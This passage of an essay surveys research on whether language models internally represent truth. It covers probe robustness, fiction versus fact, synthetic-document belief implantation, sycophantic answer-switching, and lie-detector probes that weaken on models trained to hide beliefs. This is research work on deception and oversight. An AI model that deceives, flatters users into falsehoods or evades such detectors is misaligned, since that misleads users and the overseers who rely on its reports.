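They also used a probe to filter Llama-3.1-8B's answers to trivia questions, with 20 answers per question. Before filtering, 55% of the answers were correct. The probe accepted about 80% of them, and 64% of those were correct, which implies that only about 20% of the rejected answers were correct. The signal therefore carries information about accuracy, but more than a third of the accepted answers were wrong.

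### Typos, word order and translation

If a model has learned where Paris is, a spelling mistake in a statement about Paris should have little effect on the model's internal signal of truth. Haller and colleagues tested this with over 2,000 probes on ten models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. They added typos, scattered punctuation marks, and rearranged clauses into the word order of the Star Wars character Yoda, as in "Much to learn, you still have." They also translated the statements into French and Spanish. They trained new probes on each altered version, so a low score can't result from testing a probe on text unlike its training examples.

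They measured how unfamiliar a text was by its perplexity, which is e raised to the average of −log P(next token | tokens so far). A model with a perplexity of 10 on a text is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing between ten equally likely tokens. They checked this measure using a model whose training text is public and found that statements had higher perplexity when their phrases were rarer in that text.

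Besides two types of activation probe, the study tested a prompt that gave the model six examples and asked whether a statement was correct, then compared the probabilities the model gave to the two possible answers. On unaltered true-or-false statements about subjects such as cities and animals, all three methods had an AUROC of at least 0.96 with Llama-3.1-8B. The score usually fell as alterations made the text less familiar. The table gives the slope of AUROC against perplexity, so a more negative number means a steeper decline.

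| Model | Activation probe, simple statements | Activation probe, MMLU | Asking the model, simple statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | −0.45 | −1.30 | −0.71 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.43 | −1.76 | −0.64 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | −1.53 | −5.30 | −0.37 |
| OLMo-2-13B | −0.62 | −1.20 | −0.70 |
| Gemma-3-4B | −0.07 | 0.29 | −0.08 |
| Gemma-3-12B | −0.17 | 0.08 | −0.19 |

The activation probes declined most steeply in the largest model, but when Haller and colleagues asked the Llama models directly, the largest declined least on the simple statements. Size therefore has no consistent effect here. The slopes are also hard to interpret. Haller and colleagues call them standardised, but when a line relates only two variables, a fully standardised slope can't go below −1. If the slopes measure change per unit of perplexity, a model's slope could be steep because its perplexity rose little rather than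 because its AUROC fell a lot. The table is good evidence that the signal weakens in most of these models, but weak evidence about which model's signal is most robust.

Typos, stray punctuation and unusual word order lowered the AUROC roughly in proportion to how much they raised perplexity. Translation did not measurably raise perplexity, but it still weakened the signal considerably in Llama-3.1-8B. So unfamiliar wording, at least as measured by perplexity, can't fully explain why the signal weakens.

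The signal also varied by subject. In marketing, where Llama-3.1-8B answered 90% of the multiple-choice questions correctly, the AUROC on unaltered text was 0.91. In college mathematics, where it answered 33% correctly, not far above the 25% it would get by guessing, the AUROC was 0.52. We should expect this difference if the signal depends on what the model has learned.

### A shallow signal or a failure of retrieval?

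Haller and colleagues conclude that language models learn "shallow, non-robust knowledge representations". The knowledge may instead be sound but harder to retrieve when the text is unfamiliar. A model uses the same parameters for a misspelled sentence as for a clean one, so whatever it learned about Paris is still stored there. The typo would interfere with the steps that lead from the text to the stored fact.

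Some alterations also make the task harder for any reader. For example, adding two letters to "Niamey is in Niger" produces "Niamey is in Nigeria", which is false. Haller and colleagues inserted up to five random errors per statement and didn't test people on the altered statements, so we don't know how much of the decline is specific to language models.

Translation is better evidence for a shallow signal, because a good translation keeps all the information and is easy to read. Someone fluent in English and French who knows where Niamey is can recognise the fact in either language. But the translations were done by machine and may contain mistakes. Haller and colleagues also found that, for the MMLU questions Llama-3.1-8B had answered correctly in their original wording, the signal declined about as fast as for the whole set. So a correct answer to one wording doesn't guarantee a robust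 signal for others, but both explanations would predict that.

A more informative experiment would have the model rewrite the altered sentence in standard English before researchers recorded its activations. If the signal returned, the model had originally failed to retrieve what it knew. If the model rewrote the sentence correctly and the signal stayed weak, that would favour the shallow reading. Existing results suggest that both explanations are partly right. Probes that transfer from statements about sums to statements about cities, or from statements to exam questions, detect more than memorised wording, but how well a model can use what it has learned still depends on the wording.

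*Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) instead interprets internal states as mainly reflecting whether a model is recalling knowledge, not whether a statement is true. The two would usually coincide for the capitals and animals in these experiments, but a model that had learned a popular error could recall it in the same way as a fact. Marks and Tegmark similarly acknowledge that they can't distinguish truth from common belief using their simple, uncontroversial statements.

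Under any of these interpretations, the signal reading of the separation claim is false as a general statement, because some learned internal states differ between true and false statements. Those states are fragile, which could still support a weaker version of the claim, in which the difference exists only for familiar facts in familiar wording. A defender of the embodied view might add that people's knowledge survives misspellings because it rests on more than words, but few people who know where Niamey is learned it by going there.

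### What researchers have tried on larger models

Most of this evidence comes from small models. Poulis and colleagues used models with at most 9 billion parameters, and the largest model in the other studies had 70 billion. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (Bajwa and Poesio, 2026) still used Llama-3.1-8B. Small open models take little compute to run, and outside researchers can't record the activations of commercial models whose developers keep the parameters private.

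*Did you lie?* (Cooney, 2026) covers the widest range of model sizes. It tested four lie detectors, two of them activation probes, on 31 open models with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters. When prompts gave the models a reason to lie, all four detectors worked better on more capable models. This fits the trend that Bao and colleagues found. But a lie detector is meant to detect a conflict between what a model writes and what it has learned, and a model can state a falsehood without that conflict.

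Cooney also tested the detectors on 13 models trained to hold hidden beliefs and state the opposite. Both activation probes did much worse on these models, possibly because they had partly relied on features of the prompts that encouraged lying. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) tested eight earlier probes and found that many failed when models played characters with false beliefs. They call for training data in which truth does not coincide with other properties a probe could detect instead.

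## Whether that signal follows the world or only the text

A probe that sorts true statements from false ones could be responding to common belief instead of truth. To tell which, researchers need cases where a model's training text contradicts the facts. Popular misconceptions provide some, as does fiction, because millions of pages give the same account of events that never happened. Researchers can also create cases by implanting false facts in a model.

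If a model contains only estimates of what people are likely to write, as Quattrociocchi and colleagues hold, its activations should be similar for a famous novel and a history book, and any claim should come to look true if enough documents repeat it. Those who think text carries enough information expect a more mixed result. Critics and encyclopedias describe Hogwarts as a school in a series of novels and Eton as a school in Berkshire, so a model could learn from text alone that only Eton exists. A model should also resist a new false claim if the rest of its training text contradicts it, and accept it otherwise. The view that blames training and scoring makes no separate prediction about the signal, because its theorems concern what models write.

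### Truth inside a story

"Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor" is true in *The Lord of the Rings*, but Frodo never existed. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) tested whether a probe trained on sentences like this also works on ordinary facts. They collected about 1,200 statements of each of four kinds (definitional, empirical, logical and fictional), half of them true, and added 4,000 short examples about ethical behaviour. One of the false fictional statements is that Captain America's real name is Tony Stark. Their main model was Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, a post-trained model from Meta, and they presented most of the statements as its reply to a request for a fact.

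Probes had an AUROC above 0.95 on the kind of statement they were trained on, and a probe trained on any one of the five kinds transferred well to the others. For example, a probe trained only on statements about characters like Frodo and Peter Pan also worked on statements about chromosomes and capital cities, and vice versa.

This suggests that the signal means something like "correct according to the relevant account". If it responded only to how things are in the world, we would have little reason to expect it to separate "Peter Pan can fly" from "Peter Pan cannot fly", since no such boy exists. People also accept the first sentence and reject the second, without being confused about whether children can fly, because they understand that the sentences are about a story.

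The transfer also can't show whether the model separates stories from reality, because the AUROC for fiction compares true statements about fiction only with false ones. Suppose a probe gave true statements about the world a score of 4, true statements about fiction 1, false statements about fiction −1 and false statements about the world −4. Its AUROC would be perfect on both sets, yet its scores would also separate real facts from statements that are true only in a story.

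Ying and colleagues found that factual and fictional statements only partly share a truth signal. They first removed the directions that separated true from false in every kind of statement. Some of the directions they then found worked across definitional, empirical and fictional statements. Others worked within one kind of statement and did little better than chance elsewhere. The "spectrum" in their title is this range from general to very specific truth directions.

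#### Answers that please the user

The signal transferred much less well when something in the conversation favoured a false answer. Ying and colleagues asked the model exam questions in science and mathematics, then asked them again with a biography of an invented expert who stated a preferred answer. In 8.5% of cases the model switched to the expert's answer. They compared these cases with others in which the expert preferred the answer the model had already given. The model agrees with the expert in both groups, so a probe can't distinguish them by detecting agreement.

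Probes trained on the five kinds of statement had an AUROC of only about 0.55 on these answers. They did about as badly on true and false statements that followed an instruction to pretend to be dishonest. Ying and colleagues reversed the labels for this second set, counting true statements as lies because the user had asked for false ones. A probe that detected literal truth would have scored near 0, and a probe that detected whether the model was doing as the user expected would have scored near 1. The probes evidently detected neither consistently.

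The low score on exam questions may be partly due to their difficulty, since the truth signal is weak in subjects where a model often gets the answer wrong. But a probe trained on all the datasets together did well on each, including both kinds of lying, so the activations contained information that the probes trained on plain facts had missed.

The gap also depends on post-training. In a separate comparison, which used base models with 8 and 70 billion parameters, probes trained on facts, logic, definitions and fiction had an AUROC of 0.74 on answers that gave in to the expert. In the post-trained versions, the AUROC fell to 0.59 and 0.62. In another family of models, the effect appeared with only one setting of the probe. Still, part of the failure seems to come from turning a text predictor into an assistant rather than from learning from text without a body.

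It is less clear whether the general direction is a single thing that the model uses. Ying and colleagues paired the correct answer to each of about a thousand factual questions with a wrong one of the same type, such as another person's name. They then shifted the activations of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model along different truth directions and measured the change in log P(correct) − log P(wrong). Directions specific to one kind of statement raised it by 0.05 on average, which makes the correct answer about 5% more probable relative to the wrong one. The general direction lowered it by 0.07. They suggest that a probe may build the general direction by adding up specific ones, and that only the specific ones affect the output. If so, researchers could read "truth in general" from the activations even though the model doesn't rely on it.

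### Telling fiction from fact

A model might use one signal for whether a statement is correct within an account and another for whether the account is about the real world. Part of judging whether an account is about the real world is recognising what could happen at all. In *Is This Just Fantasy?*, Lepori, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied sentences describing events that are probable (chilling a drink with ice), improbable (chilling it with snow), impossible (chilling it with fire) or inconceivable (chilling it with yesterday, which makes no sense).

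For each pair of types, the researchers averaged the differences in activations between matched sentences to get a direction that should separate the two types. They tested this direction on sentences from other datasets and compared it with a simpler method, which picks the sentence the model gives the higher total probability.

In the five models with at least 2 billion parameters, the directions separated every pair of sentence types at least as well as sentence probability did. Some test sentences were chosen to be difficult. For example, "The teacher bought the laptop" and "The laptop bought the teacher" contain the same words, so a method that only tracks which words occur together can't separate them. The researchers had found the directions using violations of physics, such as baking a cake in a freezer, but the test also included violations of biology, such as a person being born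 with two wings. The directions did worse in smaller models, where sentence probability was better at separating probable from inconceivable sentences.

The directions also helped predict how people judge such sentences. The last two columns of the table give estimates of the share of people who would call an event possible. Lepori and colleagues based one estimate on the activations of Gemma-2-9B, an open model from Google, and the other on the probability the model gave to the sentence.

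| Someone is about to … | People who said "possible" | Estimate from activations | Estimate from sentence probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| clean a car | 100% | 99% | 70% |
| clean a road | 97% | 94% | 62% |
| clean a cloud | 5% | 9% | 57% |
| stay awake for 5 hours | 100% | 94% | 59% |
| stay awake for 5 days | 53% | 67% | 63% |
| stay awake for 5 years | 5% | 25% | 60% |

They picked these examples to illustrate the result, but the activations also did better than sentence probability across all three datasets of human judgements. Sentence probability barely distinguishes being awake for five hours from being awake for five years, while the activations do distinguish them, even though the model has never been tired.

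This is good evidence against the idea that a model represents only likelihood. But it concerns what could happen, not what did. Both accounts of Bishop Stubbs's death describe possible events, and so does most realistic fiction. A model could do this task perfectly and still treat Sherlock Holmes as a real Victorian like Stubbs.

#### Real or fictional?

In 2026, two groups tested the distinction between real and fictional things more directly. Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training Interventions, Ex Post Facto*, gave models text such as "Is Tavoxidine real or fictional? It is" and compared the probabilities of the next word being "real" or "fictional". Tavoxidine is an invented name. The score for an entity is

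p(real) = P("real") / (P("real") + P("fictional"))

averaged over several wordings. Qwen3-14B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, gave Harry Potter a 1% chance of being real. It gave 3% to the Tyrell Corporation, the company that makes artificial humans in *Blade Runner*.

Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, ran the same test on the smaller Qwen3-8B. They matched 24 famous fictional things with real things of the same type, such as Hogwarts with Eton College and Mordor with Patagonia. The real things scored 0.994 on average and the fictional ones 0.002. They also invented 24 names and matched them with real ones, such as the mineral "orrenite" with olivine. The real names scored 0.946 on average and the invented ones 0.008.

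A model could reject "orrenite" just because the word is unfamiliar. That can't explain the result for Hogwarts, which people write about far more than most real schools. So the model distinguished whether something exists from how much people write about it. It presumably learned this from text that describes Hogwarts as part of a novel, which is what we would expect if text is enough.

These scores come from a model's output, so they don't show whether the truth signal itself distinguishes real things from made-up ones. Nutter and colleagues checked this by training linear truth probes on unrelated factual statements and applying them to statements that various things exist. In the unmodified Qwen3-14B, the probes gave these statements an average probability of being true of 76% for real things and 45% for made-up things. The signal from ordinary facts carries over, but it separates the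 two groups much less than the model's answers do. Perhaps the model works out whether something exists in a partly different way.

#### Unfamiliar statements

Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025) studied a related question in *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models*: how far statements about unreal things disturb a model's judgement of real ones. They tested 21 open models on cities, medicines and word meanings. They asked each model whether true statements were true, false or neither, then asked again with 100 other statements placed before the question. Some of these were about familiar fiction, such as Bikini Bottom, the city in the cartoon *SpongeBob SquarePants*. Others used invented names, as in "The city of Norminsk is located in Jamoates."

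The models often stopped accepting true statements they had accepted before. Among those about cities, the median model stopped accepting 27% after statements about fiction and just over 50% after statements with invented names. Among those about word meanings, the figures were 34% after fiction and 49% or 67% after invented words, depending on how the researchers made up the words.

Dies and colleagues conclude that familiarity makes a model's judgements more stable. Their result fits the idea that models recognise well-known fiction as a separate subject that has no bearing on where real cities are. A simpler possibility is that a hundred sentences of apparent nonsense make "neither true nor false" seem an appropriate answer to whatever comes next. Dies and colleagues counted that answer as a withdrawal.

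They also repeated the test on activations, by retraining a probe with the fictional or invented statements labelled as true. The retrained probe reclassified fewer than 8% of the true statements that it had originally classified as true, and fewer than 2% of those about cities. The directions that separate true from false statements were much more stable than the answers. This doesn't show that the models represent fiction and fact differently, because a probe could also stay stable if true fictional statements already resembled true factual ones.

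### Implanted facts

Training text usually contains signs that a fictional story is fiction. The documents used to implant false facts have no such signs, because they present the false claim as ordinary background.

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, implanted false claims in Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct by training it on tens of thousands of such documents for each claim. They grouped the claims by how strongly the model's earlier training text contradicted them.

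| Type of claim | Example | What the earlier text contained |
|---|---|---|
| After the end of the model's training data | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 | Nothing about the event |
| Before the end of the training data | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to the LIV tour in 2022 | Reports that contradict it |
| Subtle | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air | Technical knowledge that contradicts it |
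| Egregious | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Basic science that contradicts it |

They trained truth probes on general knowledge and applied them to pairs of statements, one matching the implanted claim and one matching the facts. For most claims, the probes classified the implanted falsehood as true and the original fact as false. Only the egregious claims often failed to produce this result.

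So the signal that the earlier probes detected can match the text even when the text is false. Indonesia did not withdraw its application, for example, but the signal still marks the claim that it did as true. The model therefore fails Nozick's sensitivity condition for these claims.

#### What stays distinguishable

A probe trained on general knowledge might miss a subtler difference between implanted and genuine facts. Slocum and colleagues therefore searched for any single direction that marked implanted falsehoods as false and genuine facts as true. They implanted 20 false and 20 true facts in a smaller model, Llama-3.1-8B, and added 20 topics with nothing implanted. They trained each probe on 59 of the 60 topics and tested it on the one left out. Including implanted true facts kept the probes from succeeding merely by detecting which facts came from artificial documents.

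These stricter probes caught most of the implanted falsehoods. They missed all the claims about events after the end of the training data and three of the five about earlier events. No such probe could therefore distinguish the model's representations of those claims from genuine knowledge. The probes could still distinguish the claims about concrete and gravity.

The view that text is enough predicts roughly this result. The signal still marked a false claim as such when a large body of other text contradicted it, but not when little or none did. The result doesn't show that the model had any access to gravity itself. The signal marked the inverse cube law as false because physics textbooks contradict it, and if they had all contained the same error, the signal would have had no basis for doing so.

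The stricter probes may also have picked up something other than falsity. Slocum and colleagues found that one of them responded partly to how normal a statement seemed and partly to whether a text was hypothetical. The artificial documents contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages do, so the probe could have relied on those words. Even if a probe separates implanted facts from genuine ones, then, the model may not represent the implanted ones as false.

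Models mostly did not discover by reasoning that the implanted claims were false, even though they still had the parameters they formed from years of contradicting text. Slocum and colleagues implanted the claim that cakes bake best at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F. In a sample of its written reasoning, the reasoning model Qwen3-32B noted that 350°F was common advice and still settled on 450°F. Giving that model more time to reason made almost no difference across six implanted claims. The results for gravity were less consistent. A model trained on the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems, but identified the law as false when asked to find the errors in a passage that stated it.

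#### Words that surface inside the model

Sutradhar and Roger measured the same change with a different method, which doesn't need a probe trained on true and false statements. It translates the activations in a model's middle layers into the words they make more likely. Right after Qwen3-8B read a claim in its instructions, they counted how many of the top ten words meant "false", "wrong" or "mistaken", and averaged the count over layers.

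| Model | Claim it has just read | Words for falsity in the top ten |
|---|---|---|
| Original | False | 0.534 |
| Original | True | 0.007 |
| Trained on documents asserting the claim | That false claim | 0.006 |
| Trained on documents asserting another claim | A false claim outside its training | 0.324 |

In the original model, the signal was higher for false claims than for true ones, even though the instructions presented the false claims as facts. After training on documents that asserted a false claim, the signal for that claim was as low as it had been for true claims in the original model. The signal still rose for other false claims, though less strongly than before. Training therefore left the mechanism partly intact and changed which claims triggered it.

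The first row seems to conflict with another result from Slocum and colleagues. When they stated a false claim in the model's instructions, without any training, their standard truth probes also tended to classify it as true. The wording may explain the difference, because they wrote 20 instructions meant to be as convincing as possible and used the best one for each claim. Or a truth probe and a count of words for falsity may detect different things. Their stricter probes did distinguish most claims that appeared only in the instructions from true ones, and the models often abandoned such claims when challenged.

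#### Damage to the boundary with fiction

Training on false documents also affected things the documents never mentioned. In Sutradhar and Roger's entity test, the average score of invented names rose from 0.008 to 0.343, while real things stayed at about 0.95. The separation between the two fell from 0.938 to 0.620. The separation for famous fiction fell less, from 0.992 to 0.925.

Nutter and colleagues saw larger effects in Qwen3-14B. After training on artificial documents, the model gave Harry Potter a 55% chance of being real, and the average gap between real and made-up things shrank from 87 percentage points to 31. The gap also shrank in linear probes, but mainly because real things fell from 76% to 60%, while made-up things gained only 5 points.

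Both groups found that the size of the damage depends on the training method, so we can't use these figures to predict what false text in an ordinary training set would do. But they show that a model learns the boundary between real and unreal, and that further text can move it. A person who read a convincing forgery about one mineral would probably not become more willing to believe in Harry Potter.

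### Popular misconceptions

Implanted facts are an artificial test, because researchers repeat one claim thousands of times and control what the documents say. Popular misconceptions are a more natural test, because a signal that followed the majority of texts would mark as true the myth that people use only ten per cent of their brains.

The best-known test of this kind is TruthfulQA, which Stephanie Lin, Jacob Hilton and Owain Evans released in 2021. It contains 817 questions that some people answer wrongly because of a misconception. The best model they tested answered 58% truthfully, compared with 94% for people. Larger models were generally less truthful than smaller ones, which was strong evidence at the time that better text prediction could mean better imitation of human errors.

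The result is now mainly of historical interest because those models came before developers routinely turned text predictors into assistants. Post-training can penalise a popular myth even when the training text makes it likely. A high score today would also be hard to interpret, because the questions have been public for five years and the answers may be in later models' training data.

Questions like these test what a model writes, but the truth signal could behave differently. The probe experiments leave this largely open because their factual statements are uncontroversial. The artificial language of Ravfogel and colleagues also leaves it open, because the majority was right by definition. A more informative experiment would apply probes to myths that are corrected in reference works and check whether the signal matched the majority or the better sources.

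#### Learning which sources to trust

To side with the better sources, a reader needs some way of weighing them. Suppose nine casual writers repeat a myth and one reference work denies it, and the myth starts with even odds of being true. If each casual writer multiplies those odds by 1.2 and the reference work divides them by 20, the final odds are 1.2⁹/20, or about 0.26 to 1, which is a probability of about 20%. A reader who saw the same ten texts but gave the reference work no more weight than a casual writer would get odds of 1.2⁸, or about 4.3 to 1, which is a probability of 81%.

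*Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov et al., 2023) tested whether ordinary training produces anything like this weighting. The researchers gave famous people meaningless aliases and trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model on definitions, which stated whom each alias stood for, and on questions and answers about the person under that alias. Each definition began with one of two tags, both random strings of letters. Definitions with the first tag always agreed with the answers, while those with the second never did. For example, if a definition with the first tag identified "xyz" as Cleopatra, the answers described xyz as a queen.

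They then trained the model on new definitions with both tags but no questions or answers, so the tag was the only clue to whether a definition was reliable. When they tested the model on questions about the new aliases, it relied more on the definitions with the first tag. The tags had no meaning before the experiment, so the model must have learned the difference during the first stage of training. The effect was small but consistent over 20 repetitions. It became noticeable in models with a billion parameters, grew with model size, and shrank when the tags were less reliable.

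One result doesn't fit well with the others, and Krasheninnikov and colleagues couldn't explain it. When they asked the model directly for the name behind an alias, it did better on definitions with a third tag that it had never seen than on those with the reliable tag. The order changed when they combined the two stages of training. The model may have learned to discount the unreliable source more than to trust the reliable one, but that wouldn't explain why it did better with the new tag than with the reliable one.

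The experiment supports the view that text is enough in one important respect, because nobody told the model which source was reliable and the training objective had no term for reliability. But "reliable" here means only that a source agrees with other text in the training set. The model would treat a source as equally reliable if it always agreed with a set of mutually consistent errors. According to Slocum and colleagues, earlier research suggests that models settle conflicts between claims either by how often a claim appears or by how trustworthy its sources look. For popular myths, frequency and apparent trustworthiness can favour different answers, and a model's answer may depend on which has the stronger effect.

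### Relying on testimony

A truth signal that follows the training text can still track the world, as long as the text does. If Bishop Stubbs had died at sea, the obituaries would have been different, and a model would probably represent a different sentence as true. Researchers who implant a fact break the connection between the text and the event. The result shows that the model depends on that connection, but it doesn't show that the connection is missing in ordinary cases.

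People depend on text too. When false records mislead a historian, we would normally say that she had no independent way to check them, not that she can't tell history from fiction.

The philosopher David Hume held that we are justified in trusting testimony because we have observed that it usually matches the facts. A language model trained only on text has never made such observations, so a defender of the embodied view could say it lacks this justification. But critics such as C. A. J. Coady have replied that people have personally checked at most a tiny part of the testimony they accept. Most of what people call checking is asking someone else or looking at another document.

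The implanted claims show where observation would help. Anyone with an oven could bake a cake at 450°F, find it burnt outside and raw in the middle, and stop trusting the recipe. Someone who read that Indonesia had withdrawn its application to join BRICS could not test the claim this way and would have to look for another report.

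## Whether models act on the signal when they write

A model could carry a truth signal that has no influence on its choice of words. Researchers could then tell from its activations that Bishop Stubbs did not die on the railway, even as the model wrote that he did. For anyone reading the output, the result would be the same as if the separation claim were true. Earlier steering experiments had mixed results. Marks and Tegmark changed a model's true-or-false verdicts by shifting its activations, but shifting activations along the general truth direction that Ying and colleagues found made correct answers slightly less likely.

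The claim that the lack of a body explains the confusion also depends on whether models act on the signal when they write. Post-training gives a model examples and rewards but no senses. If it can get a model to act on information the model already has, then the lack of a body was not what prevented the model from using that information.

### Recognising a name

The best-understood case concerns people the model has never read about. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) studied it in the company's Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model released in October 2024. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, they broke the model's activations down into features, patterns that tend to become active for one recognisable idea, such as Michael Jordan or first names in general. They mapped which features strengthen or weaken others on a given prompt, then tested the map by changing features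 in the model itself.

Haiku received the words "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" without the usual conversation format, so it behaved like a base model and continued with "Pickleball". When asked as an assistant which sport Batkin plays, it produced an apology and a statement that it could find no record of him. The model had the same parameters and lacked information about Batkin both times.

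A group of "can't answer" features produces the apology. Features that respond to any conversation between a user and the assistant activate this group, so the model declines by default. An unfamiliar name makes the group more active. If the question is about Michael Jordan instead, features for known people and known answers suppress the group, and the model writes "Basketball".

When the researchers strengthened the known-answer features in the Batkin prompt, Haiku named a seemingly random sport, in one case chess. When they weakened those features in the Jordan prompt, Haiku sometimes gave replies such as "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified".

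The same mechanism can lead a model to make up an answer. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, Haiku named a famous paper on image recognition that he didn't write. It declined to answer when asked the same about Josh Batson, a less famous researcher who worked on the study. Karpathy's name had weakly activated the known-answer features, which held back the "can't answer" group even though the model couldn't name a paper he had written. Suppressing the known-answer features eventually made Haiku decline the Karpathy question too.

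This mechanism detects whether a name is familiar, not whether an answer is true. It still stops the model from writing some plausible falsehoods, which is more than the separation claim allows, though a defender of that claim could say that familiarity is just another kind of likelihood. How much of the model's behaviour the mechanism explains is less certain. The researchers needed strong interventions to get these effects, and activating the unfamiliar-name features was not enough to make the model decline to answer about Jordan. Their method gave them satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

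Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, had already found similar features in Google's open Gemma 2 models. They asked the models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got every fact wrong. They looked for features active on nearly all of one group and almost none of the other. The best features distinguished known from unknown entities across all four types. One was active for "Michael Jordan" and another for the misspelling "Michael Joordan".

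Next, they asked the post-trained version of the smaller model 100 questions about unknown entities. Strengthening the "unknown" feature made the model decline to answer almost every time. Removing that feature's direction from the model's parameters made it decline much less often. Strengthening the "known" feature had a smaller effect, though it could make the model invent details about a player who doesn't exist. The "unknown" feature also reduced the attention from later parts of the model to the name, which they normally use to retrieve facts about the entity. The effects were weaker in the larger Gemma model and in Llama 3.1 8B.

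Ferrando and colleagues found these features with a tool trained on the base model, yet the features controlled when the post-trained model declined to answer. This is the most important detail for judging whether the lack of a body explains the confusion, because it means that text prediction alone had produced a signal of what the model could recall. Post-training seems to have connected that signal to the words "I don't know".

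### Right answers that models don't give

Recognition helps a model decide whether to answer at all. Once it answers, it may still pass over a correct answer that its activations favour. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, measured how often this happens. For each question they collected many possible answers, paired every correct one with every incorrect one, and calculated

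K = (pairs in which the correct answer scores higher) / (all pairs)

They could compute K from any score, and they used three. The first was the probability that the model would write the answer. The second, P(True), was the probability that the model would reply "True" when asked whether the answer was correct. The third came from a linear probe on the model's activations.

The question "Which company is Volvo B58 produced by?" shows how the three can differ. The B58 is a bus, but BMW makes an engine with the same name. These are the scores from Gemma 2 9B:

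| Answer | Correct? | Probability of writing it | P(True) | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | Yes | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | No | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | No | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| K | | 3/8 | 5/8 | 8/8 |

The model would usually write "BMW", although its activations ranked both correct answers above all the wrong ones. Over about 1,700 questions and three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, K was on average 40% higher for the probe than for the best score based on output. The gap was 57% for Gemma but only 14% for Llama.

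For 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one even though the model never wrote it in 1,000 attempts. The probe was probably not just picking out unusual answers. Its correct training examples were mostly the model's first-choice answers, and its incorrect ones came from more random sampling, so any bias from this training should have favoured answers the model was likely to write.

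Using the probe to select from the 1,000 sampled answers raised average accuracy modestly, from 21.2% to 23.7%. Accuracy would have reached 32.0% if the correct answer had always been among the candidates.

Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, found larger gains on some kinds of question. They sampled 30 answers to each question and used a probe to choose one. Accuracy changed little on questions the model already mostly got right, but it rose by 30 to 40 percentage points in some cases where the model usually gave the same wrong answer or switched between a right and a wrong one. Some of that improvement is to be expected, because accuracy can hardly fall on questions the model nearly always gets wrong. When tested on a different kind of task from the one they were trained on, the probes also rarely did better than simple measures based on the model's output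 probabilities, which suggests that the information is partly specific to each task.

These models are small and old. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, looked for the same gap in 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, whose activations outsiders can't inspect. They took 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, for example that the band Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. A fact counted as stored if the model could supply it after reading the passage that leads up to it. It counted as known if the model could answer questions about it in two phrasings and in both directions, from band to club and club to band.

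The strongest models had stored 95 to 98% of the facts but could not directly recall 26 to 34% of them. When the models reasoned before answering, that share fell to 11 to 12%. Rare facts were harder to recall than popular ones even when the model had stored both. GPT-5 answered 83% of questions in the original direction and 74% in reverse. In multiple-choice tests, however, models recognised the answers to reverse questions about as well as the answers to original ones, or better.

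The size of the gap depends partly on the definitions. A fact counts as stored after one success, but as known only if the model passes all four questions. If a model answered correctly in each direction for 85% of facts, and the two directions were independent, only 72% of the facts would count as known. But the definitions can't explain why reasoning recovers so much. When a model names the wrong band and then gets it right after writing a few paragraphs of reasoning, the information must already have been in its parameters, because the facts require no long deduction and the model consulted nothing else.

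The control reading of the separation claim is therefore partly correct, since information about the right answer often doesn't reach the output. But more text was enough to correct many of these failures, so the lack of a body does not explain them.

### How confident a model is

In 2022, Saurav Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic asked models to judge their own answers and found the judgements relatively well calibrated. This is evidence against Quattrociocchi and colleagues' argument that a model's expressed doubt is only another likely phrase, because such doubt would be unrelated to the model's errors. In OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4, the base model's probabilities on multiple-choice exam questions closely matched how often it was right. That model had been trained to predict text, and the post-training that turned it into an assistant made the match worse.

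Calibration doesn't guarantee that a model can pick out its own errors. A model that is right half the time and always 50% confident is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't show which answers are wrong. AUROC measures how well a model's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones. When Orgad and colleagues used Kadavath's method on trivia questions, Mistral-7B-Instruct scored 0.66 and Llama-3-8B-Instruct 0.73. On mathematics they scored 0.48 and 0.62. Probes that read the activations at the exact words of the answer, such as "Hartford" in a sentence about Connecticut's capital, scored at least 0.83 in all four cases. The models' stated judgements of trivia answers therefore contain information about errors, but much less than the activations do.

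Another approach is to see whether a model contradicts itself. Semantic entropy, which Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues described in 2024, groups several answers to the same question by meaning and calculates

H = −Σ p log₂ p

where p is the share of answers in each group. Suppose a model answers ten times when asked what year Stubbs died. "1901" and "He died in 1901" go in the same group. If five answers say 1901, three say 1896 and two say 1903, H is about 1.49 bits, which is a warning that the model may be guessing. If all ten say 1901, H is zero.

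But H is also zero if all ten give 1896. The method detects only disagreement, so it misses any error the model repeats every time. Popular myths and implanted facts are likely to produce such errors.

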